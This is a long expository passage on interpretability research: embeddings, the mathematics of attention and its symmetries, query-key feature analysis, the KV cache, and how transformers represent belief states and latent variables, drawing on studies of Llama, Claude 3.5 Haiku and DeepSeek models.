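The token embeddings of language models did about as well. Llama-2-7B's embeddings, averaged over the tokens of each name, accounted for 53% of the variation in latitude, 60% in longitude and 52% in year of death, before any attention or feed-forward step had processed the names.

Barenholtz also looked for the words that accounted for the signal. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places were closer to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". The names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "mozambican". Closeness to some of these words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of the words states a coordinate.

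The resulting map is crude. For places with their own Wikipedia vector, half the predictions from GloVe were off by more than 3,480 kilometres. Within a country, the predicted and true positions were almost uncorrelated (0.06 for latitude and 0.05 for longitude). A probe trained without any places from a given continent did worse there than guessing the average position. So the vectors mostly group places by country and region, as one would expect from shared vocabulary.

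Word vectors also reflect social categories. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Garg and colleagues, who measured how close the names of occupations were to male and female words in vectors trained on Google News. This closeness correlated at 0.50 with the actual share of men and women in those jobs. The paper also describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues, who measured how closely the names of 20 social groups were associated with warmth and competence in 600 billion tokens of online text. A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that warmth and competence will be unrelated or negatively correlated, but in the vectors they were positively correlated. These measurements reflect how people write about the groups, which may differ from what the groups are like.

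### What a map in the embeddings proves

If simple counts of word pairs already contain a rough map, finding one inside a language model is weaker evidence of a learned world model than it seems. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make this point about social structure as well as geography. They count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function could not have extracted it from the network's input. They add that a full row of co-occurrence counts is so long that some linear function of it will fit almost anything, so a fit is informative when it needs only a few main components. A few components are enough to recover the circle of months.

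Their argument needs some care when applied to language models, whose input is a list of token numbers. The number for "Lisbon" contains no geographic information. The co-occurrence table describes the whole training text, and training had to extract the pattern from it. The network has learned something about where places are, in the ordinary sense of "learned", since a probe can roughly read their positions from its weights. But a map in the embeddings does not show that later layers use it, or that the network does any more with places than a compressed table of word pairs would allow.

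It also doesn't show that the network has nothing better. Barenholtz says explicitly that his results do not rule out internal models of the world. For the same places, the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B accounted for 88% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Text statistics and facts about the world are also not necessarily alternatives, because the world partly shapes the statistics. "December" occurs near "ski" partly because of when it snows. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the vectors representations of the world.

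To separate the two explanations, Barenholtz suggests using cases in which the text gives a place or date that differs from the one its words normally imply. If a story makes Paris a town in Australia, for example, the token embedding of "Paris" cannot reflect the change, so the new location has to come from elsewhere in the story, through attention.

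## Query, key and value vectors: what each one holds

In a story that moves Paris to Australia, the new location can reach a later mention of "Paris" only through attention. An attention head does this with three vectors per position. It multiplies the position's residual stream vector, x, by three matrices of weights:

q = W_Q x, k = W_K x, v = W_V x

The resulting query, key and value vectors are all much shorter than x. In GPT-2 Small, each has 64 entries, while x has 768.

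### The attention formula

To update position t, the head compares the query at t with the key at every position s that it can draw on:

score(t, s) = (qₜ · kₛ) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Without the division, keys with more entries would tend to produce larger scores. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

a(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σᵣ exp(score(t, r))

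The head then takes the average of the values, using these weights, and a fourth matrix converts the result back to the length of the residual stream:

output at t = W_O Σₛ a(t, s) vₛ

Suppose d is 2, the query is (2, 0), and two earlier positions have keys (2, 0) and (0, 2). The dot products are 4 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives scores of 2.83 and 0, whose exponentials are about 16.9 and 1. The attention weights are therefore 16.9/17.9 ≈ 0.94 and 1/17.9 ≈ 0.06. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the weighted average is (9.4, 0.6), which is nearly a copy of the first value. Researchers say the head "attends to" the first position. Doubling the query would raise the first weight to more than 0.99, so the length of a query affects how concentrated the weights are.

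### Why single coordinates have no fixed meaning

In this example, it is tempting to think that the first coordinate of a query or key stands for something. But the same scores can come from very different vectors. Take any invertible matrix A, and multiply all the queries by A and all the keys by its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ. Every dot product stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀk) · (Aq) = kᵀA⁻¹Aq = k · q

For instance, let A have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiply the query by A and the keys by its inverse transpose. The query (2, 0) becomes (2, 2), the key (2, 0) stays the same, and the key (0, 2) becomes (−2, 2). The dot products are still 4 and 0. The two keys were equally long and at right angles, but afterward one is about 1.4 times as long as the other and the angle between them is 135 degrees. Since A and its inverse transpose can be built into W_Q and W_K, two networks can have keys that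 differ this much and still give the same output for every text.

The matrix A has d² entries, so each head has d² degrees of freedom that make no difference to its scores. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) also trained a small model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and found that the weights drifted along these degrees of freedom under AdamW, a standard training algorithm. When Morrow reset the query and key weights to a standard form every 200 steps, the model learned just as well.

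Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix A leaves the attention scores unchanged if every query is multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the choice of A. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the score also depends on how far apart two tokens are. To leave the scores unchanged at every distance, A can only rotate and scale each pair, which takes two numbers per pair. For keys with 128 entries, A therefore has 128 degrees of freedom instead of 16,384.

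Even so, lengths and angles remain arbitrary, because each pair can be stretched by a different amount. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function, though they do not dispute that it works well in practice. They suggest comparing two keys by how much the score would change, on average, if one replaced the other. This measure is the same whichever axes the network uses.

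Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles between its keys are facts about that network. They argue that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from the angles has to show that they come out the same in other training runs.

Values have a similar freedom. Multiplying every value by an invertible matrix S and replacing W_O with W_O S⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Rotary encoding does not restrict the choice of S, because the values enter after the head has computed its attention weights (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026). *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing networks at lower numerical precision, uses this freedom to rotate the value vectors to suit the storage format. The meaningful quantity is W_O v, which is what a position would add to the residual stream if it received all the attention.

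### What makes a query match a key

Queries and keys are best studied together, because only the match between them has a fixed meaning. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which features produce a match.

The experiments started with an artificial task with a known answer. In each trial, a single attention head receives 16 vectors. Each vector encodes one of ten labels and two codes, z₁ and z₂, which are random strings of +1s and −1s. Fixed random matrices turn the label and codes into the vector's 32 numbers, with some noise added. The head also receives a selector vector, made by passing only the codes of one of the 16 vectors through different matrices. It has to output the label of the vector whose codes match the selector's. The trained heads were right 99% of the time. In a second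 version, the codes were continuous numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and accuracy fell to about 85% when the keys had only eight entries.

The codes are latent variables in the strict sense. The experimenters draw them at random and generate the data from them, and the head receives only the data. To find where the head encodes z₁, Lee and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the query from a selector and paired it with two keys. One key, k⁺, had the same z₁ as the selector, and the other, k⁻, had a different z₁. Both had the same randomly chosen z₂.
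2. They multiplied every entry of the query by every entry of k⁺, which gives a square table, and averaged the tables over many samples. They did the same for k⁻.
3. They subtracted the second average from the first. Anything unrelated to z₁ contributes equally to both, so it cancels.
4. They applied singular value decomposition, which splits a table into simple patterns of different strengths. Each pattern pairs one direction for queries with one direction for keys. The number of patterns needed to make up 99% of the table's total squared size is the estimated rank, or how many dimensions the head uses for z₁.

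For example, suppose each code is a single +1 or −1. The query is (z₁, z₂), the matching key is (z₁, z₂′) and the other key is (−z₁, z₂′), where z₂′ is drawn independently. The product of the first entries is always +1 for the matching key and −1 for the other, while the remaining products average to zero. Subtracting the other key's table from the matching key's therefore leaves 2 in the top left corner and zero elsewhere. This difference has rank 1 and picks out the first coordinate, which holds z₁.

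On the artificial task, the method found the correct rank for both codes as long as the keys had enough entries to hold them separately. With fewer entries, the head stored both codes in overlapping directions (superposition), and the estimated ranks were wrong. In one head with a three-symbol z₁, the queries and keys formed eight clusters at the corners of a cube, one for each possible code. The query clusters lined up with the key clusters.

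Lee and colleagues then swapped the z₁ and z₂ parts of the correct key with those of another key and left the rest of both vectors unchanged. Over 51,200 test samples, this moved all the attention from the correct position to the other one. Swapping the same number of random directions had a much smaller effect.

The task also exposed a weakness in the method. When there was enough room, the head matched each symbol in a code separately instead of treating the code as a unit. The method still returned z₁ as one feature with several dimensions, because the experimenters had defined it that way. It can find where a head encodes a feature that experimenters have specified, but it cannot show which features the head represents separately.

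### Categories and boxes in Llama

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. Some of its attention heads act as filters. Given a list of mixed items followed by a category such as "fruits", they attend to the fruits. Using 2,000 such prompts, Lee and colleagues selected the three heads that did this most clearly. They took the query from the last token and compared the keys of items in the requested category with the keys of the other items.

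For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the difference had rank 1, meaning that a single direction was enough. Together, the five categories took up five of the 128 dimensions in the head's keys. A request for fruit produced a query that lined up with the keys of fruits. In 1,000 new prompts, swapping these five dimensions between the keys of two items shifted attention from, say, a fruit to an animal. This worked far better than swapping five random dimensions, but some attention stayed on the original item.

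The second test was about entity binding, which means keeping track of which things belong together. A prompt might list nine objects and their boxes, starting with the apple in Box O and the banana in Box Z, and end with the question of which box holds the banana. A head could find the right box in at least two ways. It could use order, selecting the second box because the banana was the second object, or identity, selecting the box that goes with "banana".

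Lee and colleagues isolated order by asking about the same object every time while shuffling its place in the list. They isolated identity by comparing pairs of prompts that differed only in the object asked about. They did this for nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random swaps did almost nothing. The order directions also worked for objects that Lee and colleagues had not asked about when computing them.

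These ranks are approximate. Changing the axes of the queries and keys does not affect the exact rank of a table, but it can affect how many patterns pass a 99% cut-off, because stretching one axis makes the patterns along the others relatively weaker. The interventions are stronger evidence, though they measured where the heads attended, not whether the model named the wrong box.

A score is a sum over the parts of the query, so one can calculate how much of it comes from order, identity or neither. In one worked example, identity contributed more than order, perhaps only because it has more dimensions. The breakdown also showed errors that were not visible in the final attention weights. The order part added to the score of one wrong box, and the identity part added to the score of another. Some of the scores came from neither part. Lee and colleagues describe a third mechanism from earlier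 research, in which the model uses an answer it has already computed to find the box again. That could account for some of the remainder, but they did not test it.

### Comparing a character count with a line width

In these examples, the query and the key encode the same thing, such as a category, but a head can also compare two different quantities. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed maximum width. The model receives only token numbers, and the text doesn't state the width, so the model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the limit from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit.

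The limit on line length is a latent variable in the statistician's sense, because it is a hidden quantity that explains where the line breaks fall. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters. The first line, "Four score and seven years ago our", has 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the limit is between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40 characters, so the limit must be 40 or 41. In tests with limits from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

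A linear probe on the residual stream can read the number of characters so far in the current line, accounting for 98.5% of its variation. But the model encodes this count along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in these averages. At tokens that mark line breaks, the model encodes the length of the line they end along a similar curve.

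Certain attention heads compare the number of characters so far in the current line with the length of an earlier line. The query comes from the current position and encodes the character count, while the key comes from an earlier line break and encodes the length of the line it ends. Counts and lengths each lie along a curve, and the head's weights rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger length. The same rotation works for any line length, so the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full.

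A dot product can compare the character count with the width because both are represented as positions on a curve. If they were positions along a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to the count times the width, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking where the two matched. On a circle, the dot product of two points depends on the angle between them and is largest when they coincide. Suppose each character corresponds to two degrees. Rotating the counts forward by ten degrees makes a count of 45 coincide with a width of 50, and a count of 75 with a width of 80. The model's curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same.

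One head of this kind is not enough to distinguish all the distances that matter. Gurnee and colleagues examined one whose output was about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all these distances.

To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues changed it. In one prompt with a 50-character limit, the last line had reached 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum", which needs ten more, including a space and a full stop. They replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations that encodes 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. When they erased the same six dimensions while the model processed ordinary text, its predictions of line breaks became much worse, but its other predictions changed little. In both experiments, they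 changed the residual stream from which the head computes its queries and measured the effect on the model's output.

Queries, like all activations, are not latent variables in the strict sense. They can contain estimates, but in these examples they mostly encode what the head has to find or compare. The query at the end of the box prompt encodes features of the box the question asks about, and the query in the line-breaking task encodes a count that anyone could check.

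Keys are not latent variables either, but the keys at line breaks come close to estimating one, the limit on line length. The length of a finished line is a rough estimate of that limit, usually a little low because the next word did not fit. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the evidence from several lines, so it is unclear whether any single key holds the model's best estimate. The keys in the box prompts encode order and identity, which can be read directly from the text.

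### What values pass on

Queries and keys only determine the attention weights, so whatever a head passes on must come through the values. In Lee and colleagues' artificial task, the keys must therefore contain the codes, which let the selector find the right vector, and the values must contain the label, which is the answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses value vectors to count the characters since the last line break. Soon after a break, certain heads in the first layer attend almost entirely to it, and further along the line they spread their attention over recent tokens instead. A head's output indicates a low count when it attends to the break, and a higher count, based on an average of about four characters per token, when it gives the break no attention. The values of the recent tokens then adjust the higher count up if those tokens are longer than average, or down if they are shorter.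 Each head's estimate is crude, but the sum of five heads' outputs accounted for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across the first two layers accounted for 97%.

Here, the head produces the count by combining value vectors in proportions that depend on how far along the line the current token is, so no single value vector contains the count. A value vector can therefore encode something different from the head's output.

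Values also differ by layer. In a network that adds position information only inside attention, the first layer's values are token embeddings multiplied by a fixed matrix. They depend only on the token, so they are no more estimates than the embeddings are. Deeper in the network, the residual stream at a position already includes information from earlier tokens, so the value computed from it can carry something inferred, such as the location of Paris in the altered story. A value is an estimate of a latent variable only if the residual stream already contained such an estimate, because multiplying by W_V selects and rearranges information without adding any.

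### Attention weights as a hidden alignment

There is an older sense in which attention involves a latent variable. In machine translation, each word of the English sentence usually comes from a particular word of, say, the German one, but the data do not record which. Statisticians call this hidden link an alignment. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention*, ask whether attention weights are probabilities for it. With z as the position of the source word, x as the German sentence and y as the next English word, a true latent variable model would compute

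p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(z = i | x) p(y | x, z = i)

A model that treats the source word as a latent variable would make a separate prediction for each possible source word and then average the predictions. Ordinary attention averages the vectors first and makes one prediction from that average. The resulting predictions can differ a great deal. In this invented example, two German words are equally likely to be the source, and there are three candidate English words, A, B and C.

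| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores if the source is the first word | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Probabilities from those scores | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Scores if the source is the second word | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Probabilities from those scores | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Prediction from the average scores (2, 2, 3) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

Averaging first makes C the top choice, even though C is the second choice whichever German word is the source. If one source word had all the weight, the two methods would give the same result.

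Deng and colleagues trained translation networks with ordinary attention and with attention treated as a latent variable. On a standard German–English test, ordinary attention scored 32.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the exact latent variable model scored 33.3. A faster approximation to the latent variable model, which they called variational attention, scored up to 33.7. Variational attention also raised the score from 24.1 to 25.0 on a larger English–German test.

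A latent variable model can also revise its estimate of the alignment after seeing the English word, just as a second flip changes the estimate of a coin's type. Variational attention does this with a separate network that uses the whole translation, but ordinary attention has no such step.

These networks used attention once per translated word. Deng and colleagues noted that the best transformers of the time had the equivalent of 150 attention queries per word, and doubted that their approach could scale that far. If each of the 150 queries chose one of ten source words, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ combinations.

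Attention weights in a transformer have the form of a probability distribution, but the network does not use them as one. They can still behave like an estimate when a head has a single right position to find, as in the box prompts. But in the line-breaking heads, the weight on the line break depends on how much room is left, and there is no hidden source whose probability it could represent. Attention weights also don't fully show what affects the output, because they leave out the values. Lee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation*, which found that attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance.

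### The key-value cache

At each step of generating text, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Since these do not change, the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache, which *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes as a way to avoid repeating calculations. The software does not need to store old queries, because each query is used only at its own position.

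The cache is also the only channel through which earlier tokens affect later ones, because attention uses only the key and value from each earlier position. Information about the story so far can therefore influence the next prediction only if it is in the cache or can be computed from the cache and the current token. The cache does not include what the final layer adds at an earlier position, so that information can affect later tokens only through the choice of the next token.

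A fact may also be stored outside the entry for the word that stated it. If someone deleted the keys and values for "Australia", the network might still place Paris in Australia, because the entries for later tokens could already contain that information. Hao and Linzen saw something similar in BERT, where information about the subject's grammatical number moved to the verb.

The cache grows with every token, which is expensive. If a layer has 128 heads with 128 entries per key and per value, it has to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reduced this with a design called multi-head latent attention. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, each layer first compresses the attention input at a position, h, into a short vector, c, and then computes the keys and values of all its heads from that:

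c = W_down h, k = W_up-K c, v = W_up-V c

The software stores c instead of the full keys and values. It also stores one small extra key, shared by all the heads, which carries the rotary position encoding. If c has 512 entries, the software would store 512 numbers plus the extra key, instead of 32,768 numbers.

DeepSeek calls c a "compressed latent vector". "Latent" here means only that c is a compressed code, like the short vector inside an autoencoder. The name does not imply that c holds more meaning than the keys and values the network computes from it.

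Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, normally store a separate c for each pass. *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) aims to reduce that storage. DeepSeek's later design, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), keeps several kinds of compressed entries, some of which cover more than one token. In such a model, a researcher who wants to change the stored key of a single word, as Lee and colleagues did with the boxes, may find that the word has no entry of its own.

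## Activations as estimates of hidden states

The keys at line breaks came close to estimating a hidden quantity, the limit on line length. For a stricter test, researchers can invent a hidden process and train a network on the tokens it generates. After each token, they can calculate the best possible estimate of the process's hidden state and compare it with the network's activations.

### Hidden Markov models and belief states

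A hidden Markov model describes a process that is always in one of several unobserved states. At each step, the process produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on its state, then stays in that state or moves to another. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.

Suppose there are two states, and each persists with probability 0.9. State one produces the symbol A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and state two does the reverse. An observer who knows these numbers, but not the state, starts from even odds and sees an A. The probability of state one is now

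(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The state may change before the next symbol, so the probability drops to

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the second symbol is also an A, it rises again:

(0.74 × 0.8) / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) ≈ 0.92

The list of probabilities for all the states is the belief state, here (0.92, 0.08). Unlike the estimate of a coin's type, it depends on the order of the observations. The probability of state one is 0.42 after A then B, but 0.58 after B then A, because the latest symbol is the best evidence about the current state. The observer also never becomes certain, since the state may have just changed. Even in an endless run of As, the probability of state one never exceeds about 0.96.

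Both steps fit into one formula. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces x and moves to state j. If η is the belief state before the symbol, written as a row, the new one is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

In the example, the table for A has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying even odds, (0.5, 0.5), by this table gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum of those two numbers gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

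Two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same probabilities for everything that follows. An ideal predictor can therefore discard the history and keep only the belief state.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer does something similar. Their main process, Mess3, has three states and three tokens. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and has its own most likely token, which it produces 85% of the time.

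A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Each token moves the belief towards that token's corner, by an amount that depends on the previous belief. The set of beliefs that sequences of tokens can produce is therefore a fractal, made up of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each token, and each copy contains three smaller ones. This fine detail means that a match with a network's activations is unlikely to be an accident.

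The transformer had four layers and a residual stream with 64 entries. It received sequences of up to ten tokens and was trained only to predict the next one. Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the final layer's residual stream to the correct belief state. The resulting points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

They also checked that the regression had not created the pattern. The error was about the same when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they paired each activation with the belief state of another input chosen at random, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

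Mess3 is an easy case in one respect: its next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that predicts well must have the belief available at the final layer in some form, although not necessarily a linear one. In the paper's second process, different belief states can give the same next-token probabilities. The process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. After the first bit, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, whichever bit it was, but an observer must remember it to predict the third.

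This process has 36 belief states. Many of them give the same next-token probabilities, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full arrangement, so Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers, which also gave the regression more inputs.

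Shai and colleagues did not follow up these probes with interventions or identify how the layers carry out the update. Training tends to produce a linear representation, but the task does not require one. The paper cites a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without one.

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so no network could infer from the tokens which one the experimenters used. The data do determine the probability of every possible continuation, and Shai and colleagues argue that a network should represent beliefs about the states of the smallest model that gives those probabilities.

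### Separate beliefs about separate things

Real text depends on many hidden variables, such as the writer's mood and the topic. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief about all the combinations takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. If the five variables are independent given the tokens so far, the probability of a combination is the product of five separate probabilities, so the belief takes only two numbers per variable, or ten in total.

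Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five independent processes and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Three were Mess3 processes and two came from a more general class, but all five needed two numbers each. The transformer received only the merged tokens, with no sign that each one was a combination.

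After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. If the network had represented a single belief about all the combinations, 135 dimensions would have been needed to account for 95%. The main network's residual stream had only 120 entries, too few to hold all 242 numbers in that belief, but networks with up to 480 entries also tended to represent separate beliefs.

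Shai and colleagues then varied one process at a time with the others fixed. The five sets of activations took up 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so each process had a nearly separate subspace. The token embeddings, which used about 12 dimensions, already had this division. They represent what each token implies about each process, while the later activations represent the current beliefs.

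In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. Each token was then evidence about all five processes or about none, and an observer could not tell which, so beliefs about the processes were no longer independent. Keeping those beliefs separate made the predictions worse. Even so, the networks' activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that size when 20% of tokens were replaced, and later expanded when there was more noise. The researchers see this as a built-in bias toward separate beliefs, but it could also reflect a more general tendency for the biggest improvements to come first in training.

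### A walker on a grid

A belief state contains enough information to predict the entire future, but a single prediction may require much less. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines this difference with a walker that starts at the origin of a square grid, moves left, right, up or down, and must reach a set endpoint after exactly 20 steps. Small transformers receive up to eight of its moves and learn to predict the next one.

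The walker's position and the number of steps so far are enough to predict the rest of the walk, regardless of the order of the earlier moves. Predicting only the next step often takes even less information. If the walker has to finish at the origin and is there now, all four moves are equally likely, whether it has taken two steps or six. In another version, obstacles at (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0) mean that a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) can only go up or down, with equal probability. The next-step probabilities are the same at all three points, but the probabilities for later steps differ because only (0, 0) is the endpoint.

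The transformers encoded the full position anyway. Just after the first attention step, their activations contained x/t, y/t and log t, where (x, y) is the position and t is the number of steps. The researchers showed this by reversing the usual probe and predicting the activations from these three quantities, which accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation and so left little for anything else to explain.

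The attention head gives nearly equal weight to every move so far. The value vectors for left and right point in opposite directions, as do those for up and down. After the moves right, right, up and left, the average of the value vectors encodes (¼, ¼), which is the position (1, 1) divided by the number of moves.

Well-trained networks had almost the same representation at this stage in every version of the task, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1. The feed-forward step then turned that representation into next-step probabilities for each network's own version, and the similarity fell sharply, from 0.82 to 0.43 in one comparison.

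Sixty recurrent networks trained on the same task, which read one token at a time and update a single running state, predicted just as well. Probes could recover the position and time from these networks, but both were mixed with a good deal of other information. Optimal prediction in this task requires the position, but a network doesn't need a separate stage to represent it.

The walker's position is not a latent variable in the strict sense, because the moves determine it exactly. In one version, the walker heads for one of two endpoints and the network's input doesn't specify which, so the endpoint is a latent variable. The walker's position and the time are enough to calculate the probability of each endpoint.

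### Why an estimate may lie on a curve

Position on a road and the mean of a distribution vary continuously, so a triangle with one corner per state cannot represent them. Networks often represent such quantities along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its character count.

In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes training a network on a simulated car in a valley between two hills. The network receives an image of the car and an action, such as accelerating left, and predicts the next image. An encoder first turns the image into a vector of 64 numbers. When the researchers plotted these vectors, the points formed a string, with nearby points corresponding to nearby positions of the car.

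Suppose the network encodes the positions from −0.4 to 0.4 along a half-circle, with −0.4 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 0.4 at (−1, 0). The midpoint of the curve represents position 0, but the midpoint of the straight line between its ends is (0, 0), which is equally far from every point on the curve and so does not represent any of the positions.

The real curve also folds back on itself, so the left wall and the goal on the right have similar vectors. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activations from position −0.4 to position 0.4 in 20 steps. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they followed the curve, but it became blurred and then jumped to the end when they followed a straight line.

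In the belief triangle, a point halfway between two corners represents even odds between two states. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly interpret the blurred car as a mixture of beliefs about its position. But every image shows where the car is, so the network had no such uncertainty to learn from.

Some of the mountain-car evidence is weaker than it looks. Distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated those outputs from the distances between each activation and the average activation for each position, so the close match is partly a result of the method. The frames in Goodfire's interactive demonstration are blends of the 20 nearest real states, so a blurry frame means that no real state is close by.

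Tests on language models are more convincing because the output is the model's own next-token probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and moved its activations from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the probability passed through the days in between, but along the straight line it jumped. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight path took the outputs on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as the curve did.

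*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B, a model trained on ordinary text, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution without stating the mean or standard deviation. These were latent variables, unlike the answer to a question about weekdays. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution, and its activations for different means lay along a curve.

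Sarfati and colleagues then changed the activations to shift the predicted mean from 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predictions centred on 500 but were far too spread out, while following the curve kept the standard deviation close to the correct value of 100. Without intervention, when the input numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean soon followed, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

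### The hidden states of ordinary text

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the hidden process or quantity in advance, but ordinary text has no agreed list of hidden states. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model with unlimited states can describe any source of tokens, so the claim that text has hidden states rules nothing out. A complete belief state would also be too big to store, since even for a board game such as Othello it would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A network would have to compress it, perhaps by keeping separate beliefs, and the theory does not yet predict what the network would leave out.

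One way to get closer to ordinary text is to add a hidden variable to it. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used Google's Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, nudging its activations at each token in one of eight unrelated directions, which served as the hidden states. The states formed a ring, and the active state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on the documents.

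An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process would identify the state correctly 76% of the time. A linear readout from the smaller model was correct 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and accounted for 49% of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs. But the figures for a control model, trained on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven, were 52% and 41% on the same documents. Most of the smaller model's performance therefore came from detecting the effect of each nudge on the text, and only a little from having learned which state was likely to follow which.

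The ring showed up more clearly in the average activations for the eight states. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible ring orders, but explained only 38% of the variation. Jerpelea did not test whether the model used this arrangement, and acknowledges that the hidden variable is still an artificial addition to the text.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, a model trained on ordinary text, without deciding in advance what the hidden states were. He grouped related sparse autoencoder latents and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. Such a shape can arise by accident if each latent covers its own region, so Levinson therefore required the position within the shape to predict next-token probabilities better than any single latent did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed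 this test, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

The most promising candidate seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for "I", "you" and "he or she". Pushing activations towards a corner produced the expected kind of text more often than it did in any random group (a score of 0.42 against at most 0.36). But this candidate passed the prediction test only near the corners, where there is little uncertainty to represent, and a second language model could not reliably recognise text from the "you" corner. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. The true hidden state of each passage is unknown, so nobody can check whether a point inside the triangle represents an accurate belief.

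## What counts as a world model

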